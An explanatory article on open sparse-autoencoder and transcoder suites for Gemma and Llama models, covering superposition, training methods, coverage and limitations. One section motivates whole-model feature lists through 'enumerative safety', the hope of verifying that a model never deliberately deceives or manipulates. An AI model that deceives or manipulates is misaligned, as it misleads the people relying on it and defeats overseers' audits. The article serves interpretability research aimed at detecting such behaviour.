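# Open sparse-dictionary suites covering every layer of Gemma and Llama models

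## How a sparse dictionary describes a model's activations

Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are public collections of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, small neural networks that researchers fit to the internal activity of a larger language model. Each one learns many directions and expresses the model's activity at each token as a sum of a few of them. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. A group at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute released Llama Scope in 2024 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the directions seem to stand for recognisable concepts, so researchers use the collections as approximate inventories of what a whole model represents.

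In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that a sparse autoencoder had extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Gemma Scope* that work on more modern models had mostly covered a single layer, often in proprietary models. They argued that tracing a computation through a model requires dictionaries at every layer and sublayer.

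### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Gemma and Llama models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they output a probability for every possible next token. The model first looks up a vector for each token, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

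Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can reflect that "river" came earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In outline, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

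Both sublayers add their output to a running total, the residual stream, rather than overwriting the vector they receive. After the last layer, the model converts that total into its prediction. Lieberum and colleagues describe the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single sublayer typically contributes a small fraction of the stream, so an error that is large relative to that sublayer's output can be small relative to the stream.

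An activation is the vector at one point in the model for one token. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) fits dictionaries at four sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, the residual stream after the MLP, and the MLP itself, where the dictionary predicts the MLP's output from its input.

### Why single neurons do not match single concepts

The simplest inventory would list each neuron with the concept it responds to, which is partly possible for some image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending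 on context.

Elhage and colleagues trace this to superposition: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are present at once. The simplest example has one dimension and two features, a and b, each either zero (absent) or positive (present). The network stores their difference, h = a − b, and recovers them with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When at most one feature is present, ReLU(h) equals a and ReLU(−h) equals b. When both are present, they partly cancel and the readout fails. If each feature occurs independently on one token in 100, the readout fails on one token in 10,000, whereas a network that reserved the dimension for a would miss b on one token in 100.

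Networks learn this arrangement on their own during training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When a network had five features, two dimensions, and features that were nearly always present, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features became rare, it stored more than two. In larger runs, the extra features first formed opposite pairs, as in the example above, and then more complicated shapes. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because doing so requires a non-linear step that filters out small amounts of interference.

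Spaces with thousands of dimensions have much more room because they contain a great many nearly perpendicular directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The number of dimensions still limits how many features can fit. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each of N features is active with probability p, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to −N p log p. For a fixed number of dimensions, the limit on N is nearly seven times higher for features that occur once in 1,000 tokens than for those that occur once in 100.

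Networks can also compute on features stored this way. In another experiment by the same group, a network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features. Once the features were rare enough, the network learned a useful approximation in which each neuron responded to a mix of features. Some neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones, so the mix showed up only in their weaker activations. Anyone who names a unit from its strongest examples alone could easily miss the other features it responds to.

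*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. For example, two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are at right angles in a space of two neurons, but both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes would separate them. Superposition is harder to undo because there are more feature directions than dimensions.

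How much superposition real language models contain is a separate question, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. Their best argument for expecting a lot is that language models have information about many rare things, including people who are only modestly well known and whose names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

### The autoencoder and the transcoder

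A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the longer list from the activations alone. It has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function that makes every strength zero or positive and most of them exactly zero. Early dictionaries used ReLU for σ; the suites use variants named JumpReLU and TopK. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Each entry of the dictionary, called a latent, consists of a row of E that controls when and how strongly it switches on and a column of D that it adds to the reconstruction. There are many more latents than dimensions of x. The smaller dictionaries in Llama Scope, for example, have about 32,000 latents, eight for every dimension of x.

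Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower a loss. Gemma Scope uses

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of nonzero strengths. Without such a penalty, the autoencoder could use any number of latents on every token, and nothing would push it towards separate concepts. Training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent.

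A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but a different target. Its encoder takes u, the input to an MLP, and its decoder predicts y, the MLP's output, so the squared error becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². This makes it easier to follow a computation, because each latent links a condition on the MLP's input to an addition to its output, while an SAE trained on the output describes only the output. The whole transcoder can also replace the MLP.

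### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the constant vector c is zero, and the activation is (1.2, 1.7). The third latent alone, at strength 2, gives (1.2, 1.6), which misses the second coordinate by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. The first two latents, at strengths 1.2 and 1.7, reconstruct the activation exactly.

| Active latents | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.005 | Loss if λ = 0.02 |
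|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Third at 2 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| First at 1.2, second at 1.7 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Second at 0.1, third at 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The loss is 0.01 + λ with one latent and 2λ with two, so a penalty λ above 0.01 favours one latent and a smaller penalty favours two. (If the third latent can take its best strength, 2.08, the error and the crossover both fall to 0.0036.) The activation is the same in every row, so whether the description uses one latent or two depends on the penalty the researcher chose.

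The pairs in the last two rows both reconstruct the activation perfectly with two latents, so the loss does not favor either. Earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the strengths instead of their count. That rule would pick the second and third latents, whose strengths sum to 2.1, compared with 2.9 for the other pair. If the number of active latents is fixed in advance, the selection still depends on the limit chosen. A limit of one selects the third latent, and a limit of two allows either pair.

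A real SAE encodes every token with a fixed formula instead of solving this puzzle separately each time. Training sets both the formula and the directions to reduce the average loss over billions of tokens. This gives the penalty more influence, because it also affects which directions enter the dictionary. Suppose the model has only two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they often occur together in the proportion 3 to 4. With a latent for that combination, the penalty applies to one active latent instead of two each time it occurs.

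*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, describes the same problem with coloured shapes. A model might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions and combine them freely. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape. Each coloured shape would then activate one latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty would be lower for the longer, less informative list. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide SAEs do something like this in practice, and they cite work on toy models where it happened. They leave open whether it makes the dictionaries less useful.

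### Three measurements

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It is the quantity that the penalty pushes down, and lower means sparser.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the mean squared error of always predicting the mean activation. A score of zero is perfect, and a score of one is no better than predicting the mean. He et al. instead report a score they call explained variance. They divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without subtracting the mean, and subtract the result from one. This choice can change the score substantially. In the example above, an error of 0.01 is 0.2% of the activation's squared length, 4.33. If the mean activation were (1, 1.5), predicting it would give a squared error of only 0.08, and the same error of 0.01 would count as 12.5%. Scores from the two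 suites are therefore not directly comparable.

Delta loss measures damage to the model's predictions. The researcher replaces the true activation at one site with the reconstruction, runs the later layers on it, and records how much the next-token loss rises. That loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.916, a delta of 0.223. FVU weights errors equally in every direction, whereas delta loss reflects only the errors that later layers respond to. Neither metric measures whether a latent corresponds to anything in particular. Lieberum and colleagues say the field has no agreed metric for the quality of an SAE or of its latents.

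### Latents and features

The literature uses "feature" in two senses. Llama Scope (He et al.) uses it for the entries of a dictionary, as most earlier papers did. Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) reserves it for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent and calls the learned entries "latents". The second usage is safer because a latent exists once training ends, while its match with a feature is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

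Researchers also have no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define satisfactorily and worked with three candidate definitions. The one they had most in mind was a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. SAEs further assume, as He and colleagues set out, that activations break down into independent interpretable features, that each feature is a direction, with the length along it giving the feature's strength, that only a few features are active at a time, and that there are more features than dimensions. He and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have published modifications and counterexamples. A dictionary fitted on these assumptions will return a sparse list of directions whether or not the model is organised that way.

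### What a whole-model list is for

Ordinary testing can show that a model behaved well on the inputs someone tried. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, even on inputs nobody thought of. They proposed going through all of a model's features, an approach called enumerative safety. With a complete list, one could make statements about every feature, which would cover unknown problems as well as expected ones. Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, wrote the next year in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) that a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over", and described the idea as vague and highly speculative.

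A claim about all of a model's features needs a list that contains every one, and rare features are the most likely to be missing. Superposition also rules out an obvious way to check for missing features, which is to find a direction, remove it from the activations and search what remains. The directions aren't at right angles, so removing one damages other features. Some of a model's knowledge may not be stored as directions at all. The Google DeepMind researcher's post gives the example of how a knight moves in chess. A network could look up an explicit representation of the rule, or it could produce legal knight moves with a collection of circuits and heuristics, without representing the rule itself anywhere.

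Each entry also needs a correct description. Researchers usually describe a latent by looking at the text that activates it, which works only if the latent's meaning shows in that text. The same post gives the example of a loop counter, which has a clear role in a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. The post also reports a milder case found in practice. In small models, some latents marked singular and plural nouns within a grammatical circuit, but their strongest examples across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. Neither description was simply wrong, but a list with one label per latent could include only one of them.

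Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features wouldn't show how the model uses them. Elhage and colleagues expected any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too, so finding a deception feature proves little, because a model needs one to summarise a spy novel. They hoped to claim that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which requires an account of the computation linking features to each other and to the output. In another example from the post, a latent for Arabic text doesn't show how the model recognises Arabic. The model might only detect the letters, or it might respond to grammar. To find out, a researcher has to trace the connections back through the attention sublayers and MLPs of earlier layers, which requires a dictionary at every layer along the way.

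## What each suite covers, layer by layer

Each of the three suites has dictionaries at every layer of at least one model. The suites differ in the models, sites and widths they cover, and in whether they describe a base model, trained only to continue text, or a chat version, trained further to answer users.

The table combines the contents listed by Lieberum and colleagues for Gemma Scope, by He and colleagues for Llama Scope, and in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for the newest suite. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 10 is the eleventh. Widths are powers of two, so 16K means 16,384 latents and 1M means 1,048,576.

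| Suite | Model | Layers | Sites | Widths | Version | Training tokens per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | Attention, MLP, residual | 16K, 65K | Base | 4 billion (16K), 8 billion (65K) |
| | Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | Transcoder | 16K | Base | 4 billion |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 12; also 5 and 19 at 1M | Residual | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K, 1M | Base | 8 billion; 16 billion at 1M |
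| | Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | Attention, MLP, residual | 16K, 131K | Base | 4 billion (16K), 8 billion (131K) |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 20; also 9 and 31 at 1M | Residual | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | Base | 8 billion; 16 billion at 1M |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 9, 20, 31 | Residual | 16K, 131K | Chat | 4 billion (16K), 8 billion (131K) |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 of 46 | Residual | 131K | Base | 8 billion |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | Attention, MLP, residual, transcoder | 32K, 131K | Base | Not stated |
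| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All (18, 26, 34, 48, 62) | Attention, MLP, residual, transcoder | 16K, 262K | Base and chat | Not stated |
| | The same five | Four per model | The same four sites | 16K, 65K, 262K; residual also 1M | Base and chat | Not stated |
| | The same five | The same four, jointly | Crosscoder on the residual stream | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | Base and chat | Not stated |
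| | Gemma 3 270M, 1B | All, jointly | Cross-layer transcoder | 262K, 524K | Base and chat | Not stated |

### Full sets and partial sets

Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each layer it has dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, each in a narrow and a wide version. That makes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 dictionaries for 2B and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 for 9B. Most of the suite's other dictionaries are for particular experiments. For example, at layer 12 of 2B and layer 20 of 9B, the residual-stream dictionaries range in width from 16K to 524K, each twice as wide as the one before, so researchers can study how width affects a dictionary.

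Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 dictionaries in the main release, with each combination of model, layer, site and width counted once. They trained several dictionaries with different sparsity penalties for each combination, for a total of over 2,000. They divide the dictionaries by model and site into nine repositories on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

Gemma 2 27B, the largest Gemma 2 model, has dictionaries at only three of its 46 layers, all on the residual stream. Researchers can use them to study what the model represents at those layers, but not how one layer's latents produce the next layer's. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B has the same limitation. Transcoders exist only for Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher who wants to replace the MLPs of 9B with transcoders has to train them.

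Llama Scope is more uniform. It covers four sites in each of 32 layers at two widths, for a total of 256 dictionaries. It includes transcoders at every layer of an 8B model, which Gemma Scope lacks for its 9B model. But it has only one sparsity setting and no dictionaries for the chat version.

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope use "attention output" for slightly different vectors. An attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel, and a matrix then mixes their results into one vector. Gemma Scope fits its dictionaries to the head outputs, joined end to end, before this mixing, while Llama Scope uses the output of the whole attention layer. A Gemma Scope attention latent therefore shows how much each head contributes to it. To compare the latent's direction with one in the residual stream, a researcher must first apply the mixing matrix and the normalisation step that follows.

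Gemma Scope 2 extends full coverage to every size of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. Each layer has SAEs at three sites and two kinds of transcoder, ordinary and skip. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so its latents don't have to describe the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. With two widths and two sparsity levels for each, there are 20 dictionaries per layer. The five base models have 188 layers in total, as do the five chat models, so the all-layer sets alone contain 7,520 dictionaries.

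For everything except full circuit analysis, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card recommends the sets at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, over the all-layer sets. It recommends a width of 64K or 256K (65K and 262K in the table) and a medium L0, between 30 and 60. The all-layer sets have only two target L0s, about 10 and about 100. Anyone who wants to cover every layer therefore has to use sparser or denser dictionaries than the recommended ones, and their directions may differ.

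The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers. A crosscoder reconstructs the residual stream at all four selected layers with a single set of latents. Each latent reads from one layer and can add to the reconstruction at that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does something similar for the MLPs, but across the entire model. Each of its latents needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. An 18-layer model has 171 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a 62-layer model has 1,953. McDougall and colleagues note that the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, which probably explains why only the two smallest models have CLTs.

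The release also includes versions trained from different random seeds for the CLTs and for one setting of each type in the four-layer sets. Researchers can use these to check how much a dictionary depends on its seed. As of July 2026, Gemma Scope 2 was the newest suite on Google DeepMind's product page.

### Goodfire's single-layer dictionaries

The company Goodfire took a narrower approach to Llama. In September 2024, its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* described an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Three months later, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) presented the latents at one intermediate layer of that much larger model.

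Goodfire wanted to steer the models, which means changing a latent's strength while the model runs to change its answer, and one well-chosen layer can be enough for that. McGrath and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, narrow and sparse dictionaries near the middle of a model worked best for steering. They expected wider dictionaries in early or late layers to be better for classifying text.

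Goodfire also removed latents that it considered harmful. McGrath and colleagues report cutting about 30% of the latents for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Those shares include dead latents, which never switch on, so they don't show how many Goodfire removed for their content. An auditor searching for criminal or violent concepts would still find relevant latents missing, although safety researchers could ask for the full versions.

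Users accessed these dictionaries through a demonstration website and an API. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated both. Researchers can download the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries and run them on their own machines, so they don't depend on a company to keep a service online.

### Compute, storage and licences

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 petabytes. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

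The storage is so large because an activation takes up much more space than the text that produced it. According to He and colleagues, a token of text takes 2 bytes, while one activation in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8,000, and each layer has several activations to record. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer fill about 110 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues kept the data because they wanted to train many dictionaries on it. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

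He et al. did not use a stored archive of activations. Their system runs Llama until a temporary buffer is full of activations, trains on a shuffled selection, and refills the buffer when half of it has been used. They say this makes it possible to train a dictionary for an 8B model on a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The drawback is that the system must recompute the same activations to train dictionaries of different widths at the same site. Their approach is still more realistic for a university group that wants to check a suite by retraining part of it.

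Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement reports about 110 petabytes of stored data for the third suite, nearly five times as much as for the first, Gemma Scope. It also reports more than 1 trillion trained parameters in total, compared with hundreds of billions in Gemma Scope.

Both Gemma suites have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them with attribution. As Lieberum and colleagues point out, this licence covers only the dictionaries. The Gemma 2 models have their own licence with different terms. The Llama Scope paper names no licence, so the repository is the place to check before redistributing the Llama dictionaries.

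### Why the number of latents overstates the number of concepts

Gemma Scope has more than 30 million latents in its main release. Llama Scope has 128 combinations of layer and site, each with a narrow and a wide dictionary:

128 × (32,768 + 131,072) = 20,971,520

That is about 21 million latents. The same calculation for the all-layer sets of Gemma Scope 2 uses 188 layers and four sites:

188 × 4 × (16,384 + 262,144) = 209,453,056

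This total covers only the base models, with one sparsity level and one kind of transcoder. Adding the chat versions doubles it to about 419 million.

These totals combine many descriptions of the same activity. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of their 30 million entries probably overlap. It is more useful to start with one dictionary per layer, at one site, so the next table uses the residual stream and the widest dictionary available at every layer.

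| Model | Layers × width | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 × 65,536 | 1.7 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 × 131,072 | 5.5 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 131,072 | 4.2 million |
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 × 262,144 | 4.7 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 × 262,144 | 16.3 million |

McDougall and colleagues chose one set of widths for all five Gemma 3 models, so differences in the number of latents are not evidence that one model represents more concepts than another. Gemma 3 270M has almost three times as many latents here as Gemma 2 2B, with roughly a tenth of the parameters. It also has the same number per layer as Gemma 3 27B, which is a hundred times larger.

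Even the smaller totals include some concepts more than once. Whatever layer 5 adds to the residual stream remains there until a later layer cancels it, so the dictionaries at layers 6, 7 and 8 may each have a latent for it. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, their first method selected latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They solved this by working upwards from the earliest layer and, each time they selected a latent, excluding the latents in later layers that responded most strongly to its direction.

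They don't report how many latents they excluded. For Gemma 2 2B, the 1.7 million residual-stream latents could correspond to anywhere from about 65,000 concepts, if every concept lasted through all 26 layers, to 1.7 million, if no concept lasted beyond a single layer and each latent matched a different one.

Dictionaries for different sites also overlap. If the MLP at layer 10 writes a direction for French text, the MLP-output dictionary, the transcoder for that MLP, and the residual-stream dictionary can each have a latent for it. The three latents may be useful for different kinds of analysis, but an inventory of concepts should include French text only once.

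The narrow and wide dictionaries overlap only partly. He et al. took a latent at layer 15 that responds to significant historical events, particularly harmful ones, and looked for the most similar directions in a narrow dictionary, a wide one and an older type of SAE trained for comparison. They plotted 36 latents with short descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four descriptions mention only World War II, under various names, and five mention only COVID-19 or the coronavirus. The wide dictionary also had a latent for Brexit, whose closest match in the narrow dictionaries was a general latent for historical movements.

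So a wider dictionary adds some new latents along with the repeats. The example can't show what proportion are new, because He and colleagues chose latents that were already similar. Two latents with similar descriptions also may not be duplicates, since one could respond to the war's battles and the other to its dates.

A single dictionary can also contain repeats. Goodfire often found "echo" latents that seemed to activate on similar inputs. Its SAE used the older penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths, which is the same for two copies at strength 0.5 as for one at strength 1. The suites should be less prone to such echoes because their sparsity measure counts a second copy as another active latent.

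Some latents may correspond to nothing. He et al. considered a dictionary satisfactory if about 10% of its latents stayed off throughout a sample of 100,000 tokens. If that share held across Llama Scope, about 2 million latents would stay off. Some would represent very rare concepts and others would be training failures, but the sample is too small to show which are which.

### What the suites leave out

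None of the suites has a dictionary for attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier positions each token takes information from. An attention dictionary can show that "bank" has received information about a river, but not how the model selected the word "river" as the source.

Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues both trained their dictionaries without activations from the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues also left out the tokens that introduce the user's message. Activations at these tokens are much larger than elsewhere, and the tokens are the same in every document.

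This could matter especially for chat models. Goodfire found that dictionaries trained on ordinary text transferred less well to chat, and conjectured that many of the latents that influence behaviour, such as one for answering in a certain style, occur on chat-specific special tokens. It did not test that explanation separately. If it is right, a dictionary can reconstruct the words of a conversation well and still miss some of what determines the model's response.

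Llama Scope has no chat version, and Gemma Scope has one for only three layers of one model. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes the weight of existing features, while adding some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. A dictionary trained on the base model can't have learned the new ones. Gemma Scope 2 addresses this by adapting every base dictionary to conversations.

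Llama Scope also cut each document to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Some things a model represents may only arise later in a text, such as a contradiction between two distant chapters, and the Llama dictionaries could not learn those.

McDougall and colleagues also trained the dictionaries only on text, although the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 accept images. Some latents may work for both text and images. The researchers mention that dictionaries Anthropic fitted to one of its Claude models in 2024 generalised to images. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, could respond to a photograph if the model represents the picture and the name in the same way. But the dictionaries would have had no examples from which to learn concepts that the model uses only for images, perhaps a particular texture or camera angle.

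Each dictionary reflects the mixture of text it was trained on. Gemma Scope's text follows the training data of Gemma 1, which was mostly English. Lieberum and colleagues tested the dictionaries on several kinds of document and found the most damage to the model's predictions on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and the least on formulaic mathematics problems. They attribute the poor Europarl result to the shortage of other languages in training. Llama Scope uses SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer posts, in its original proportions.

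Rare concepts are at a disadvantage in any training mixture. A concept that appears once in a million tokens occurs about 4,000 times in the 4 billion tokens used to train Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries. One that appears once in a billion tokens occurs about four times in that data, and about 16 times in the training data for the widest dictionaries. Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so a latent that helps on 16 of them barely lowers it. Using that latent for something common would almost always lower the loss more, even if the model represents the rare concept clearly.

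## How the suites were trained

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active on a token and how strongly. Both Gemma suites use JumpReLU to make this selection, while Llama Scope uses TopK during training. Gemma Scope 2 also adds loss terms that affect which concepts the latents represent.

### A learned threshold for each latent

For each latent, the encoder first computes a raw score, one entry of E x + b. Suppose a latent for French text scores between 1 and 3 on French tokens and up to 0.5 on English ones, because other features interfere. ReLU keeps every positive score, so the latent is also active on much of the English text. Lowering the latent's entry of b by 0.5 stops it from firing on English, but also takes 0.5 off every French score. Scores of 1 and 3 become 0.5 and 2.5, and rescaling cannot restore them because their ratio has risen from 3 to 5. *Improving Dictionary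 Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the problem to the ReLU's threshold, which determines whether a latent fires and is also the zero point for measuring its strength.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separated the two roles with JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

With the threshold θ at 0.75, the French scores pass through unchanged and the English ones become zero. Training adjusts a separate θ for each latent.

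The older penalty, on the sum of the strengths, distorts them in a similar way. Take a single latent with a direction of length one, and let s be the strength that would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Minimising (s − f)² + λf over the latent's actual strength f gives f = s − λ/2, so every strength comes out too low. Gemma Scope's L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for an active latent, whatever its strength. The best strength is then s itself, and using the latent lowers the loss whenever s² is greater than λ. If λ is 0.04, that means any s above 0.2.

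The L0 penalty is harder to train with. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to the slope of the loss, and for any one token the slope with respect to θ is almost always zero. If a latent's score is 0.8, moving θ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing. Over many tokens, however, a few scores will fall between 0.50 and 0.51, and the move switches the latent off on those. The average loss therefore does have a slope, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived:

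slope = p(θ) × (average of I − λ over tokens whose score is θ)

I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

Here p(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold and d is the latent's direction. By convention, x̂ includes the latent at half strength when its score is exactly θ. I is then the rise in squared error from switching the latent off on such a token. If I is above λ on average, training lowers the threshold and the latent fires more often; if it is below λ, training raises the threshold. For the single latent above, I equals θ², so the threshold settles where θ² = λ.

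Since almost no score is exactly θ, training estimates the slope from scores within a narrow window around θ. The software uses this estimate in place of the true slope of zero, a technique called a straight-through estimator. Lieberum and colleagues scaled the activations at each site to an average squared length of one, then set the window's width to 0.001. A wider window gave steadier but biased estimates, which led to good sparsity but worse reconstructions. With a narrower window, the estimates were so noisy that the thresholds failed to train and the dictionaries did not become sparse.

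The penalty affects only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder matrices are trained only on the reconstruction error. One of the researchers wrote, in a reply to a comment on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, that they had also tried using substitute slopes for the other parameters, but that this worked less well.

Activating a latent on a token lowers the training loss only if it reduces the squared error there by more than λ, no matter how strongly the concept it represents affects what the model does next.

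Retraining part of Gemma Scope to check it may be slow. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that training needed about 2 billion tokens, that L0 hardly fell for the first billion, and that attempts to use the method on a toy model failed. This is one person's experience, and Lieberum and colleagues trained for much longer, on at least 4 billion tokens per dictionary. But it suggests that a short replication could fail without revealing much about the suite.

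### A fixed number of active latents

Llama Scope uses no sparsity penalty. Its TopK rule keeps the 50 largest feature activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so training only has to minimise squared error.

Ranking latents by strength alone would be misleading, because the size of a latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its strength times the length of its decoder direction. A latent with strength 3 and a direction of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1.5, while one with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 contributes a vector of length 2 but ranks lower. The usual solution, also used in Gemma Scope, is to reset every direction to length one after each training step and discard the part of the update that would change its length. Because He and colleagues suspected that discarding part of each update made training less efficient, they let the lengths vary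 and ranked latents by strength times length. After training, they rescaled the directions to length one and adjusted the encoder to compensate.

TopK can also leave latents unused. A latent that never makes the top 50 has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal. With K fixed from the start, He and colleagues found that some latents did not activate until halfway through training. They instead began with K at 4,096, the number of dimensions in the activation, and reduced it to 50 over the first 10% of training, which gave more latents a chance to learn before K became small. Lieberum and colleagues similarly raised λ from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

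A fixed K has two drawbacks after training. Every token gets 50 active latents, whether it is a comma or part of a surprising plot twist. Whether a latent is active also depends on how strong the others are. A Brexit latent with a strength of 1 would be active if only 40 others were stronger, but inactive if 60 were.

Llama Scope dealt with both by replacing the TopK rule after training with a threshold, set so that 50 latents are active on average. Each latent then switches on or off according to its own score, as in a JumpReLU dictionary, so the number of active latents can vary. It rose to 55 on documents much longer than the training texts. Unlike Gemma Scope, Llama Scope uses one threshold for the whole dictionary, which works less well if some latents have much more background noise than others. The matrices were also trained under a slightly different rule from the one researchers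 apply when using the suite.

He and colleagues compared the directions in a TopK dictionary with those in an older ReLU dictionary for the same site. The closest matches were much more similar than those between two random dictionaries. The activation function alone therefore probably doesn't determine what a dictionary finds, although random dictionaries are a weak baseline.

### A target for L0

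With a linear penalty, researchers choose λ and find out afterwards how many latents are active. The result varies between sites and layers, which makes dictionaries harder to compare. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind replaced the linear term with a quadratic one around a target, L*. Writing n for the number of active latents, the penalty is

λ × (2/L*) × (n − L*)²

Its slope, 4λ(n − L*)/L*, is the approximate cost of one more active latent. The table works this out for a target of 50.

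| Active latents | Linear penalty | Cost of one more | Quadratic penalty | Cost of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25λ | λ | 25λ | −2λ |
| 40 | 40λ | λ | 4λ | −0.8λ |
| 50 | 50λ | λ | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60λ | λ | 4λ | 0.8λ |
| 100 | 100λ | λ | 100λ | 4λ |

Above the target, each extra latent adds more to the penalty than the one before. Below the target, extra latents reduce the penalty, so training favours switching on more of them even if they slightly worsen the reconstruction. Extra latents usually improve the reconstruction, so the count should settle a little above the target. For example, with a target of 50, the count would settle at 60 if one more latent at that point reduced the squared error by 0.8λ. A larger λ would bring it closer to 50. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried a similar penalty with a different scaling on Gemma 2 9B, and their dictionaries ended up close to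 their targets.

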